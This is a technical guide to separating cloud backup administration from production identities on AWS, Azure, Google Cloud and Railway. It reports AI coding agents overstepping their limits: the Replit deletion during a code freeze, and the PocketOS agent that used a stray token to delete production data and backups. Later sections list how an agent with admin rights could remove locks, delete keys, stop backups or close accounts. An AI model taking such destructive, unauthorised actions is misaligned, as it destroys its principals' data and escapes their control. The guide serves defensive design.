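# Isolating Backup Administration from Production Identities and Cloud Accounts

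## What backup administration is and how an AI agent can reach it

A backup is a copy of data that an organization keeps so that it can restore the data after a loss. For a long time, organizations planned for losses from failed disks, fires and accidental deletion. Intruders who want a ransom now attack the backups too, because a victim who can restore has little reason to pay. AI agents (language models that act on systems through tools and credentials, often without a person approving each step) can also cause losses that nobody intended. Backups help against an intruder or an agent only if whoever destroys production (the systems, accounts and data that run the organization's daily business) cannot also destroy the backups.

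Backup administration is the authority to create, keep, restore or delete backups, shorten how long they are kept, or cut off access to them. In a small company, the people who run production usually have this authority too, and so does any program that runs with their permissions.

### Accounts, roles and vaults

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider keeps its resources in an account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a subscription on Microsoft Azure or a project on Google Cloud, the basic units to which the providers attach ownership and permissions. The company's users and applications are listed in a tenant, its own directory in a cloud service such as Microsoft Entra ID. People and programs create, change and delete resources through the control plane, which consists of the provider's web console and its API, the interface for programs.

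A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. One role might allow its holder to start backups but not delete them. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request in place of a password. Anyone who has the token can use it, and the control plane cannot check the sender's intent. Federation lets one system accept sign-ins verified by another, so an employee who has signed in to the company's directory can enter the company's AWS account without a second password.

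A recovery point is one stored backup of one resource at one moment, and a vault is the container in which a backup service keeps recovery points and the rules for them. Google Cloud's *About backups*, which covers one of its storage services, describes backups as copies that live in a vault independently of the volume (a virtual disk), so a customer who loses the volume can restore to a new one. Not every product called a backup works this way. Retention is how long the service keeps a recovery point before it expires. Railway, a hosting company for software developers, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* documentation page.

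### Seven powers over backups

Backup administration divides into seven powers, and they differ a good deal in how fast they hurt.

| Power | Effect on the copies | Kind of loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a recovery point | One copy disappears | Immediate, unless the service holds deleted copies for a grace period |
| Shorten retention | Copies expire sooner | Delayed until the new expiry date |
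| Stop or redirect new backups | Old copies age and no usable ones follow | Delayed; it shows when someone needs a recent copy |
| Delete the vault | The container goes, with all it holds | Immediate, unless the service keeps the vault for a grace period or refuses to delete one that is not empty |
| Destroy the encryption key | The copies remain, and nobody can read them | Access at once; the data for good when the key is gone |
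| Close the owning account | Every resource in the account goes out of reach | Access at once; the data when the provider clears the account |
| Shut others out | The copies stay intact | Access only |

An administrator role that can run everything in an account normally includes most of these, and often all seven. Vault locks, which the storage service enforces regardless of the caller's permissions, mainly prevent backups from being deleted or having their retention shortened.

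The two delayed powers are easy to underrate. A company using all three of Railway's backup schedules can restore data from almost three months ago. If someone turns off all but the daily schedule, then once the older copies expire, the company can restore nothing from before last week. Corruption that went unnoticed for ten days is then permanent, even though every backup job since has succeeded. Redirecting backups is worse, because the jobs keep running while the copies go somewhere with short retention or somewhere the company does not control.

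Cloud services encrypt the data they store, and customers can manage the key themselves. Without the key, the recovery points can't be read, even if a lock protects them. Providers commonly wait before destroying a key or clearing a closed account, so an administrator who notices in time can cancel the deletion or closure. Restores usually fail during the waiting period.

An organization can lose access to its data even when nothing has been deleted, as happened in a case that didn't involve AI. Engadget's *Cloud storage is great until your vendor goes out of business* reports that Nine PBS, a television station in St. Louis, lost access to its 70-year archive in March 2026, when its storage provider ended the contract without the 30 days' notice the station expected. By April the station knew that the archive was safe on disks in an Iron Mountain data center, but Iron Mountain would not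 hand over the data because its contract was with the storage provider. The station went months without access. It sued in July, and a judge has since ordered Iron Mountain to cooperate. An AI agent that removes every other administrator's role could put a company in a similar position with a few requests.

### How an agent comes to hold rights

An agent's authority comes entirely from the credentials that the software around it can use. There are three common ways for those credentials to grant more access than anyone intended.

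The simplest way for an AI agent to reach backup administration is through a user's session. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop can run commands in a terminal where the developer has already signed in, and the control plane then treats its requests as the developer's. OAuth, a protocol for granting an application limited access to an account, allows narrower access. Railway's version lets the user choose which workspaces or projects to share, and doesn't grant an application a higher level of access than the user's own role. The sample access token in Railway's *Login and tokens* expires after 3,600 seconds. These limits keep the agent within the user's own access, but they offer little protection if the user is an administrator who grants everything.

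Companies also give roles to machines. A deployment server has to call the control plane when nobody is signed in, so it has a service role, which every program on that server can generally use. These roles tend to have broad permissions because deployment scripts create and delete many kinds of resources. That was tolerable while the script did the same thing on every run, but an agent on the same server composes new commands each time.

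An agent can also gain access through tokens left in configuration files, old scripts and notes. It reads the file in the course of its work and sends the token, without anyone granting it access. The token's scope determines what the agent can then do. Railway's *Public API* lists three scopes. An account token covers everything its owner may do in every workspace, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment (such as production or a test copy) in one project. The usual reviews of who has access also miss these tokens. In *Access groups*, Railway warns that turning on that feature, which restricts the projects people can see, does not change what a workspace token can reach. Path analysis traces how one credential leads to another.

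### Damage without malice

An AI agent can threaten backups without any wish to destroy them. When it meets an obstacle in its task, it produces a next step that looks reasonable given what it has read so far, and deleting something broken and recreating it is an ordinary remedy in a test system. Abdelwahab argues in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a person who runs a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift. He writes for Railway, whose API carried out the deletion he is explaining, so he has some interest in stressing the agent's part, but other cases support his account.

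In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software with AI, and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. This is a better response than a sterner instruction, because an instruction can influence the model but leaves its permission to delete in place.

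*Incident Report*, a customer's complaint on Railway's forum that nobody seems to have verified, describes a smaller case that shows the kind of reasoning error involved. An agent could see that certain secret settings existed but could not read their values, because Railway hides them. It mistook the hidden values for missing ones, created new storage, overwrote the settings and deployed the result in one go. An alarm for hostile behavior would have had little to detect, because every request was a normal one from a legitimate user.

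### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its database on Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. He posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the day after the deletion.

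The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which turned out to be the production one. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. The agent sent it in a single request with the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried out the request with no confirmation step, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

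Railway deletes a volume's backups along with the volume, so the backups were lost too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still had not told him whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS was running on the old copy. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of renting to them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer clients that were no longer in the database.

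The deletion surely happened on Friday, April 24. Crane puts it on a Friday afternoon, the day after April 23, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both give April 24. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

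Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ mostly because they were written at different times. When Crane posted on the Saturday, three months of data were missing. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss". On April 27 Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Both sides thus confirm the recovery, but the claim that nothing is missing seems to rest on Railway's word. Descriptions of the case as a permanent loss of three months' data are out of date, though the company did spend that Saturday without its records and without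 knowing whether they still existed.

Crane blames Cursor, whose advertised guardrails did not stop the command, and blames Railway even more. He complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full permissions, and that a backup stored inside the volume it protects is no backup. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account scope, the widest available, though he concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. He is right about the scopes, since a project token is limited to one environment, but using one would not have helped much. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critique whose writer created a Railway token to check, points out that even the narrowest kind can do anything within its environment, so a token for managing production domains could still delete production volumes. Railway's reply therefore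 does not resolve Crane's main complaint, that he could not get a token limited to domains.

The Daily WTF doubts that the backups sat on the same volume, and supposes that Railway merely deletes them together. Railway describes its backups as incremental copy-on-write snapshots, which share unchanged data with the volume, and this gives some support to Crane's account. Two facts from Abdelwahab count against it. The deletion cascaded to the backup records, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the console, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer. He does not say whether the recovery came from the original backups or the off-site copies. Crane could reach neither that weekend. In practice he had lost access to his data, and only Railway could tell him that it was still recoverable.

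PocketOS was also partly at fault, because it left a powerful token in a file and had no current copy of its data outside Railway. The Daily WTF plausibly guesses from the three-month-old copy that the company once made backups elsewhere and then stopped. It also rightly scorns the "confession" Crane got from the agent, which listed the safety rules the agent had broken. A language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation. The agent could list the rules because they were in its input, so the list is not evidence of why it generated the deletion.

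Crane wants destructive requests to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. The Daily WTF objects that most cloud APIs take a valid credential as proof of intent. Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Its console had long held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API call that the agent used skipped the wait, according to a reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway extended the 48 hours to API deletions in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, and Abdelwahab writes that it now delays the deletion of the backups as well. That would have been enough for Crane, who noticed at once, but not for a company whose agent deletes something on a Friday evening that nobody looks at until Monday. The window also seems to cover deleting a volume but not wiping it. When muckenhammer-create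 (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume on May 7, the reply made that distinction.

The agent deleted a production resource without running any backup command. The recovery points were deleted too because Railway had tied their existence to that resource, so in this setup anyone who could delete production could also delete the backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the Postgres database, now states that only off-site exports of the database survive if a project or volume is deleted. The guide supplies a script that makes these exports every night and saves them in a storage bucket. In the worked example, the bucket belongs to the same project, so the same account token can reach it. The guide mentions a store outside Railway as an alternative, but the script would then keep that store's credentials in the settings of a Railway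 service, where an agent might look.

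## What vault locks stop an administrator from doing

Like Railway's API in the PocketOS case, most cloud services carry out any request that the sender's permissions allow. Administrators have nearly every permission and can usually grant themselves the rest.

A vault lock adds a second check, based on the vault's settings and the date. If a recovery point has twenty days of retention left, the storage service rejects any request to delete it. The organization decides this when it sets up the lock, and an agent that takes over an administrator's session a month later cannot change that decision. This applies only to strict locks, and providers also offer looser ones under nearly the same names.

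### The two modes of AWS Backup Vault Lock

AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, can lock a vault in governance mode or compliance mode. Both modes block everyone from deleting a recovery point or changing its retention, including the root user, the account's original and most powerful sign-in. The modes differ in who can remove the lock.

According to AWS, anyone with the permission `backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration` can remove a governance lock at any time. A role that can run everything in an account has that permission, so it needs only one extra request to remove the lock. Governance mode does stop a backup operator with a narrow role, or a script that quits at the first error. An agent may keep going after the error. If its task is to clear out old storage and a lock blocks a deletion, removing the lock is an obvious next step.

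Customers can remove a compliance lock only during its grace time, a cooling-off period that they set to at least 72 hours. Once the grace time ends, neither the customer nor AWS can change the lock, or delete the vault while it holds recovery points. A request to remove the lock then fails with an `InvalidRequestException`, according to AWS's *DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration*.

Compliance and governance locks are easy to confuse during setup because the same command creates both. The command creates a compliance lock if it includes the `ChangeableForDays` parameter, which takes a value from 3 to 36,500, and a governance lock otherwise. Both then appear as `Locked: true`, but only a compliance lock has a lock date, so an auditor needs to check that the date exists and has passed.

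A lock can also set a minimum and a maximum retention for new backups, and a job whose retention falls outside the range fails. Recovery points already in the vault keep their existing expiry. Without a minimum, an administrator can edit the backup schedule so that each new copy is kept and locked for only one day. With a 35-day minimum, the same edit makes the jobs fail. The company still gets no new copies, but the failures appear in reports, whereas jobs that create one-day copies are reported as successful.

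### Logically air-gapped vaults

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer and any network. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a software version that AWS sells. The vault is always in compliance mode, and the customer must set a maximum retention period and a minimum of at least seven days. It seems to have no grace time, since the lock date and creation time in AWS's sample output are the same to the millisecond.

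The more important difference is that AWS keeps the copies in an account that belongs to the AWS Backup service. In an ordinary vault, backups of virtual machines stay in the customer's account as machine images and disk snapshots, and other AWS services can still act on them. Even if the vault is locked, an administrator can, for example, disable an image, which blocks restores until someone enables it again, or share a disk snapshot with an outside account, which leaks the data without deleting anything. Storing the copies in a service-owned account should prevent both actions. AWS also encrypts these copies with its own key by default.

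Copying a backup into such a vault can still fail. When AWS Backup copies a machine image there, it briefly shares the image with the service-owned account. Some companies run automatic rules that revoke any sharing with outside accounts, and AWS warns that these rules make the copy jobs fail unless they exempt AWS Backup. An agent told to clean up suspicious sharing could also make the jobs fail, even if its instructions were well meant.

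### Azure and Google Cloud

One of Azure Backup's two overlapping protections is the immutable vault, which can be disabled, enabled, or enabled and locked. Once immutability is enabled, Azure blocks the deletion of recovery points before they expire and rejects any policy that shortens retention. But anyone with the Backup Contributor role, which gives full control over backups, can turn immutability off until someone permanently locks it. In an attack on Azure, the extortion group Storm-0501 removed protections that were still reversible.

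Even when a vault is locked, an administrator can change the backup schedule, or stop backups and keep the existing copies either until they expire or forever. The lock also doesn't cover operational backups, which are snapshots that stay with the original data instead of moving to the vault.

The second protection is soft delete, which keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default and up to 180. Microsoft now enforces it in Recovery Services vaults, one of Azure's two vault types, but enforcement is complete in only five regions (West Central US, East Asia, Australia East, North Europe and East US 2). Elsewhere it is in preview. There, the web console blocks attempts to turn soft delete off, but older versions of the API still allow it and can then delete backups immediately. An agent is more likely than a person to hit this gap, because it writes its own API requests, and a model trained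 on years of old sample code could easily produce an old version number. Microsoft's *About enhanced soft delete for Azure Backup* describes an always-on setting that nobody can reverse, which should close the gap.

Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* describes a training scenario in which an attacker phishes one Backup Contributor at a fictional company, weakens the protections, deletes all the backups and the vault, and launches ransomware, all within 30 minutes. Microsoft's remedy is to require a second administrator's approval for such changes, in addition to the locks.

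Every Google Cloud backup vault has a minimum enforced retention, between one day and 99 years, that applies to each backup from its creation, even if the vault is unlocked. An administrator of an unlocked vault can lower the minimum, but only for later backups. In this respect Google's design is better than AWS's governance lock, whose removal exposes everything already in the vault. Google's optional lock stops anyone, including the project's owner, from lowering the minimum. It takes effect on a date the customer picks, and until then an administrator can remove it.

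A vault protects a backup from deletion only for its minimum retention period. If that minimum is three days and the backup plan keeps copies for seven, an administrator can delete a copy after three days. The customer can make the vault enforce the plan's full seven days instead, but only when creating the vault. Google's sample configuration for Terraform, a tool that builds cloud resources from text files, sets a minimum of 100,000 seconds, so a vault created from it unchanged protects each backup for just under 28 hours.

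### The seven powers under a lock

The table assumes the strictest lock each provider offers, already in force.

| Power | Effect of the lock | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a recovery point | Refused until the enforced retention ends | Azure's operational backups; Google backups past the minimum |
| Shorten retention | Refused for copies in the vault | New AWS copies, down to the lock's minimum or to one day if it has none |
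| Stop or redirect new backups | None | Everything |
| Delete the vault | Refused while it holds protected copies | Empty vaults |
| Destroy the encryption key | None | Any vault whose key the customer manages |
| Close the owning account | None on AWS after a 90-day wait | Covered with separate accounts, below |
| Shut others out | None | Removing roles, disabling machine images |

An administrator thus keeps every power that works without touching a stored copy.

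### Keys that can undo a lock

AWS encrypts backups with keys from its Key Management Service. A customer-managed key is one that the customer creates and can restrict, disable or delete. AWS also provides keys that it controls itself and that customers cannot delete.

One request can schedule a customer-managed key for deletion. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the key becomes unusable immediately, and AWS destroys it after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The caller chooses the period, which defaults to 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to a day longer. After that, not even AWS can decrypt backups encrypted with the key.

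A seven-day wait lasts through a weekend, unlike the 48 hours that Railway allows, but it helps only if somebody notices the pending deletion. Production may show no sign of it, because a running system often holds a working copy of the data key and keeps working until it needs the main key again, perhaps at the next restart. It therefore makes sense to set an alarm on the deletion request itself, which AWS logs.

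Backups of virtual disks and of Amazon's RDS and Aurora databases use the same encryption key as the original, while backups of files in the S3 and EFS storage services use the vault's key. An agent that removes an "unused" key from a production database therefore also cuts off access to every locked backup of that database, without sending any request to the backup service. As in the PocketOS case, the backups depend on something that production administrators control. Copying them to another account or region mostly removes this dependence, because AWS encrypts the copy with the destination vault's key.

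Key permissions can also make backups fail silently. AWS warns that if the role that runs the backups cannot use the key, the job reports success but the objects are not in the backup. An agent that tightens a key's permissions could cause this, and the daily report would still show success.

Some customers still manage their own keys because regulators or company policies require it. Doing so also gives them a record of each use of the key and the power to make data unreadable on purpose, though a lock is meant to take that power away. AWS recommends its own keys for most customers of the air-gapped vault, which seems right for anyone whose main worry is a compromised or mistaken administrator. Where rules require a customer-managed key, AWS advises keeping it in an account in a separate organization used only for recovery.

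AWS also suggests policies that refuse key deletion to anyone who hasn't signed in with a second factor. These policies stop an attacker who has only a stolen password, but they do little against an agent running in a terminal where a developer has already completed the second factor.

Most companies can't avoid customer-managed keys entirely, because AWS accepts disk and database backups into an air-gapped vault only if the source uses a customer-managed key. A practical arrangement is to use customer-managed keys in production and AWS's own key for the vault, so that losing a production key doesn't affect the copies. Customers can't change the vault's key after they create the vault. Similarly, an Azure vault that moves to customer-managed keys can't go back.

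### Day 2, day 4 and day 45

Suppose a company backs up a database every night at 02:00 and keeps each copy for 35 days in an ordinary AWS vault, under a customer-managed key. At 09:00 on day 0 it creates a compliance lock with the shortest grace time, three days, and a minimum retention of 35 days. The lock date is then 09:00 on day 3. (AWS counts in whole days to the hour. In the example in AWS's *PutBackupVaultLockConfiguration*, a 30-day setting made at 8 p.m. on January 1 gives a lock date of 8 p.m. on January 31.)

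On day 2, an agent with administrator rights tries to delete a recovery point to cut storage costs. The attempt fails because the lock already blocks deletions during the grace time. AWS still lets the agent remove the lock, so it does, and then deletes all the copies. The agent could also change the lock's settings, which administrators can do until the lock date. A new request with `ChangeableForDays` set to 36,500 would apparently move that date about a century away, while the vault still showed `Locked: true` and looked safe.

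On day 4, both requests from the same agent fail. The lock is permanent and the recovery points remain. If the agent then schedules the key for deletion with the shortest waiting period, the backups immediately become unreadable, and AWS destroys the key on day 11 or 12. If an administrator cancels the deletion on day 10, no backups are lost.

In the second case, the agent switches off the backup schedule at noon on day 10, perhaps because the nightly job was slowing down a migration. It leaves the vault and the key alone. The last copy was made at 02:00 that morning.

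| Noon on | Copies left | Age of the newest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 10 | 35 | 10 hours |
| Day 30 | 15 | 20 days |
| Day 44 | 1 | 34 days |
| Day 45 | 0 | none left |

The last copy expires at 02:00 on day 45, as the company configured it to. The lock doesn't prevent this because the agent has made no request that the lock covers. If someone had noticed on day 44, the company could have restored the copy from day 10 and lost 34 days of work. An alarm on the age of the newest recovery point would have helped, if it ran somewhere the agent's credentials don't reach. A longer retention period would only have delayed the expiry.

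### What a strict lock costs

A lock that no attacker can undo also stops the owner from correcting mistakes. AWS Backup lets a customer set a recovery point's retention to "Always". If such a copy is in a vault when the lock's grace time ends, AWS keeps it and charges for its storage forever, though the lock itself is free. Typing 3,650 days instead of 365 means paying for ten years of storage instead of one. On Google Cloud, someone who locks a minimum retention period that is too long can extend it but not shorten it.

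An agent can make this kind of mistake as easily as a person. If it has permission to start backups, it could fill a locked vault with large copies at the longest retention allowed, and nobody could remove them. A maximum retention limits the damage, so it is worth setting even though AWS treats it as optional. It has to fit the company's real schedules, though. AWS's sample command sets a range of 7 to 30 days. Under that lock, every 35-day backup in the example above would have failed, and nobody could have corrected the range after the lock date.

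The grace time lets a customer catch such errors, but an agent can also remove the lock during it. A customer who takes 30 days to check the settings leaves the vault exposed for 30 days. It seems better to test the retention values in a governance-mode vault with unimportant data, and then lock the real vault with the minimum grace time of three days. A trial run matters more for an air-gapped vault, which apparently has no grace time.

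Mistakes do less harm with soft delete than with a vault lock. Azure charges nothing for the first 14 days, so a 60-day setting means paying for 46 days of storage after each deletion, and the customer can lower the setting later for future deletions. Backups deleted by mistake can be recovered within the period, and unwanted ones are permanently deleted when it ends. The only way to delete backups early from a locked AWS vault is to close the whole account, and AWS then deletes the contents 90 days later.

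## Separate cloud accounts and the organization account above them

The security of a locked vault depends on the security of the account that owns it. PocketOS lost access to production and backups at the same time because one token covered both. The usual remedy is to copy backups to a second account that runs nothing else. One AWS design uses four accounts. The workload account runs production and makes the first backups, and a "data bunker" account holds copies in a logically air-gapped vault. Staff restore the copies into a third account after an incident and use a fourth for test restores and forensics. AWS notes that the vault could also sit in the workload account, but that a separate account isolates it better.

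### What a separate account blocks

Suppose a company has one production account and one backup account. Each night, a backup plan in production copies the database to an ordinary vault and sends a second copy, encrypted with an AWS-owned key, to an air-gapped vault in the backup account. Both vaults keep their copies for 35 days. An agent has an administrator role in production and no other credentials.

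The agent can delete the copies in the production vault if nobody has locked it. It couldn't delete the copies in the air-gapped vault even if that vault were unlocked, because AWS lets an identity in one account act on another account's resources only if both accounts permit it. The backup account permits production only to copy backups in.

The agent could instead try to take on a role in the backup account. Every AWS role has a trust policy that lists who may take it on, and in this example no trust policy in the backup account lists production. Companies sometimes add a role that production can take on, for instance so that a deployment script can check that last night's copy arrived. A role that can only list copies does little harm, but an administrator role created for the same purpose would undo the separation.

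If the agent schedules the production key for deletion, new copies fail, but the older copies in the backup account don't depend on that key. The agent can't close either account. According to AWS, closing an account from within requires signing in to the web console as the root user, not as an ordinary user or role.

The weak point is the backup plan, which belongs to production. If the agent switches it off, the copies in the backup account run out after 35 days. The agent can also edit the plan so that new copies last only seven days, if the vault allows it. AWS's sample command for creating an air-gapped vault sets a minimum retention of 7 days and a maximum of 35. If the company used the sample unchanged, five weeks after the edit it would have only a week of copies, even though every job had succeeded. A 35-day minimum would have made those jobs fail.

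This assumes the agent's sign-in works only in production. AWS warns that when backups and production share authentication, compromised credentials can block access to both.

### What an agent can do from the management account

AWS Organizations groups a company's accounts for billing and control. The account that creates the organization becomes its management account, and the others are member accounts. According to AWS's *The management account, trusted access, and delegated administrators*, the management account can create, invite and remove member accounts and apply policies to them, and it pays their bills. Customers cannot change which account is the management account.

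A company that started small may run production in its only account for years and then create an organization from it, which turns the production account into the management account. An agent given administrator rights just for production then has authority over every account the company adds later, including the backup account. AWS advises customers to keep their resources out of the management account. A company already running production there has to move it into a member account, or create a new organization and move its other accounts into it.

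If the same agent has an administrator role in the management account, the air-gapped vault still protects the copies inside it from deletion, but the agent has several ways into the account that owns the vault.

The simplest is a role called `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`, which AWS automatically adds to every member account created through the Organizations console. The role has full administrator rights in that account and trusts the management account, so the agent can become an administrator of the backup account with one request. A company can delete the role, or it can open its backup account separately and invite it to the organization, because AWS doesn't add the role to invited accounts.

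Deleting the role doesn't keep the agent out, because the management account can also assign sign-in permissions. Most organizations sign their staff in through IAM Identity Center, an AWS service in which an administrator gives a user or group a set of permissions in an account. Identity Center then creates a matching role in that account. An agent in the management account could give itself, or any user whose session it holds, administrator rights over backups.

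Central root access is more limited. It lets the management account perform a few root-user tasks in member accounts, in sessions of at most 15 minutes. One task, meant for customers who had locked themselves out, deletes a storage bucket's access policy. Some companies protect backup files with a bucket policy that denies deletion to everyone. An agent could use this task to remove that policy, but not a compliance-mode lock on the files themselves. Another task lets a member account's root user reset a lost password by email. The management account can also change that email address, so an agent with its own mailbox could in principle take over the root sign-in.

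AWS recommends moving some of these powers out of the management account by naming a member account as delegated administrator for a service. Fewer people then need to enter the management account, but the change creates another account from which an agent can reach the backups. For example, if a company delegates IAM Identity Center to a security account, administrators of that account can assign themselves rights in the backup account. An agent that triages security alerts may well run in the security account.

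Organizations also has backup policies, which let the management account apply backup plans to many accounts at once. Administrators in a member account can see these plans but not edit them. This partly fixes the weak point in the first example, because an agent in production can no longer shorten retention or turn off the schedule. It can still remove the tag that selects a database for backup, or delete the role that runs the jobs. Someone with control of the management account, however, can shorten retention for new backups across the company with one edit to the policy, or remove the plans everywhere by detaching it.

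### Limits of service control policies

A service control policy sets the maximum permissions for identities in a member account but grants none. AWS describes effective permissions as the overlap between what these policies allow and what the account's own policies allow. If a service control policy blocks an action, nobody in the account can perform it, not even an administrator or the account's root user.

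Policies set from the organization account work well against an agent that has entered the backup account through a role it should not have been able to use. For example, a company can bar everyone in the backup account from changing the vault's access policy or creating new roles. The policies also apply to accounts that serve as delegated administrators.

Service control policies do not restrict users or roles in the management account. They do apply to an agent that moves from there into the backup account through `OrganizationAccountAccessRole`, because it is then acting as a member-account role. But the agent can return to the management account and remove the restriction with one more request, as it could with a governance lock. It can either detach the policy or move the backup account to an organizational unit (a folder of accounts) where the policy doesn't apply, and then try again.

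Service control policies also do not restrict an outside account that reaches a resource through a share, or the special roles that AWS services use for their own work. Customers can limit outside access with a separate policy type, resource control policies.

An agent can also do damage by attaching a deny-all service control policy to the backup account's organizational unit. Nobody can then restore from the vault, including the backup account's root user. AWS advises testing a policy on a small unit first, because a badly written one can lock people out of services they need. An agent that tightens permissions after a security finding could easily make this mistake.

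### Closing an account

The management account can close a member account with the request documented in AWS's *CloseAccount*. Like the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, it needs only a valid credential and an identifier, in this case the 12-digit account number. The caller doesn't need the member account's root password, according to AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory*. Within a few minutes, the account's status changes from `PENDING_CLOSURE` to `SUSPENDED`.

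For the next 90 days, which AWS calls the post-closure period, the contents still exist, but the owner must reopen the account to reach them. Requests from other accounts that had access should fail too. The owner can sign in only to see bills, change account settings or contact AWS Support. To reopen the account, the owner must contact Support and pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of the closure, so a company that deals with an unpaid invoice on day 60 may be too late. After 90 days, AWS deletes everything except the account's activity logs and can't reopen the account.

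A logically air-gapped vault is a partial exception. AWS says that if somebody closes the account that owns the vault, "maliciously or otherwise", the customer can still restore or copy the backups through multi-party approval, AWS's name for multi-person authorization, which requires a set number of people to approve an operation. This works only until the post-closure period ends, so even if a company locks its copies for ten years, the lock guarantees them for only 90 days against someone who controls the management account.

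AWS also limits how many accounts an organization can close in 30 days. Its general instructions set the limit at 10% of member accounts, with a minimum of 10. *CloseAccount* sets it at 250 accounts or 20%, whichever is greater, and seems more current. Either limit would let an agent close every member account of a company with ten.

Several measures can prevent a closure, depending on where it would come from:

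- Against closure from inside the member account, a service control policy can deny it even to the root user. AWS now attaches such a policy to new organizations by default, and the same policy stops member accounts from leaving. Customers who create the organization directly through the API, or who already had one, must add it themselves.
- Against closure from the management account, a company can attach an ordinary permissions policy to the users and roles there, denying them `organizations:CloseAccount` for the backup account. AWS's *Protecting member accounts from closure with Amazon Organizations* lets the customer list the protected accounts or mark them with a tag. The list is safer, because anyone who can edit tags can remove one. Neither version stops an agent that can rewrite its own permissions, as a full administrator can.
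- AWS Control Tower, a service that sets up and governs accounts, requires the customer to unenroll an account before closing it. That adds a step, which an agent could also perform.

It is easy to accidentally grant the right to close accounts. An AWS sample policy for a user who should manage only tagging rules allows every Organizations operation, but restricts those that take a policy as an argument to tagging policies. Closing an account doesn't take a policy as an argument, so the sample appears to let this user close the backup account.

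`CloseAccount` doesn't work on the management account. The account's root user has to close it, after closing or removing every member account.

Since an agent with full rights can remove most of these protections, the company also needs to notice an account closure quickly. AWS logs a `CloseAccountResult` event and emails the closed account's root address. An alarm on the event should reach people through a channel outside the organization's own systems, and the root address should be a mailbox that somebody reads.

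### One organization or two

AWS has given two answers to whether the backup account should belong to production's organization. *Cyber resilience on AWS*, an architecture post it published in May 2026, puts everything in one organization. A recovery account owns the air-gapped vault and controls who can restore from it, and service control policies restrict that account to backup operations. Staff restore into a third account, the isolated recovery environment, which has no trust relationship with production, no network link to it and no exposure to the internet, so malware in a restored copy has nowhere to spread. AWS updated the post "for accuracy" in October 2026 and retitled it *Cyber recovery on AWS*, according to *Resilience*, AWS's index of its posts. The design described here is from the May version.

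AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends at least two organizations. The primary organization contains production and the account that owns the vault. The customer creates a second organization for recovery, with its own management account and IAM Identity Center, and sets up the team of approvers there. An account in the recovery organization can ask for access to the vault. If enough approvers agree, AWS gives that account a restore access vault, which shows the contents of the original but holds no data that anyone could change or delete.

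#### The case for one

A single organization for the production and backup accounts is simpler to run and lets the company control the backup account from outside it. Service control policies restrict even the backup account's administrators, which is useful in case an agent or intruder gains access to it. Central backup policies and logs cover all accounts. AWS Backup has also required both accounts to belong to the same organization for ordinary cross-account copies, so changing the destination isn't enough to schedule a copy to another organization.

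The drawback of a single organization is that an administrator of its management account can enter both the production and recovery environments. The May post states that the recovery environment's identities, keys and network paths "shouldn't share a trust boundary" with production, so a single organization meets this principle only if the management account is safe. The post's narrower claim, that a compromised identity in a production account can't change the backup controls, still holds.

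In a single organization, approvers sign in through the same Identity Center as everyone else, and an agent in the management account could also change who can sign in as an approver.

#### The case for two

A company with a separate recovery organization can still restore its data after losing control of its primary organization. The approvers and their sign-in are in the recovery organization, where administrators of the primary organization have no rights. An administrator of the account that owns the vault cannot separate the approval team from the vault without the team's approval.

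AWS charges nothing extra for the approval feature, but the second organization adds work. The company has to maintain another management account, decide who holds its emergency credentials, and keep another list of users up to date as people join and leave. Service control policies from the primary organization don't apply to the second one, so the company has to write new ones. AWS can create and store approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so a company elsewhere depends on that region when it needs approval. Unless staff practice restores regularly, the recovery organization may go unused for a year or more, and its approvers are likely to include people who have left the company.

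A recovery organization set up this way gives the company another route to its backup copies but holds no copies itself, because the vault stays in the primary organization. If an agent in the primary organization closes the account that owns the vault, the recovery organization can restore the data only during the 90-day period that follows. That is plenty of time for a company that notices within a week, but it may not be enough for one with a large archive that it rarely opens.

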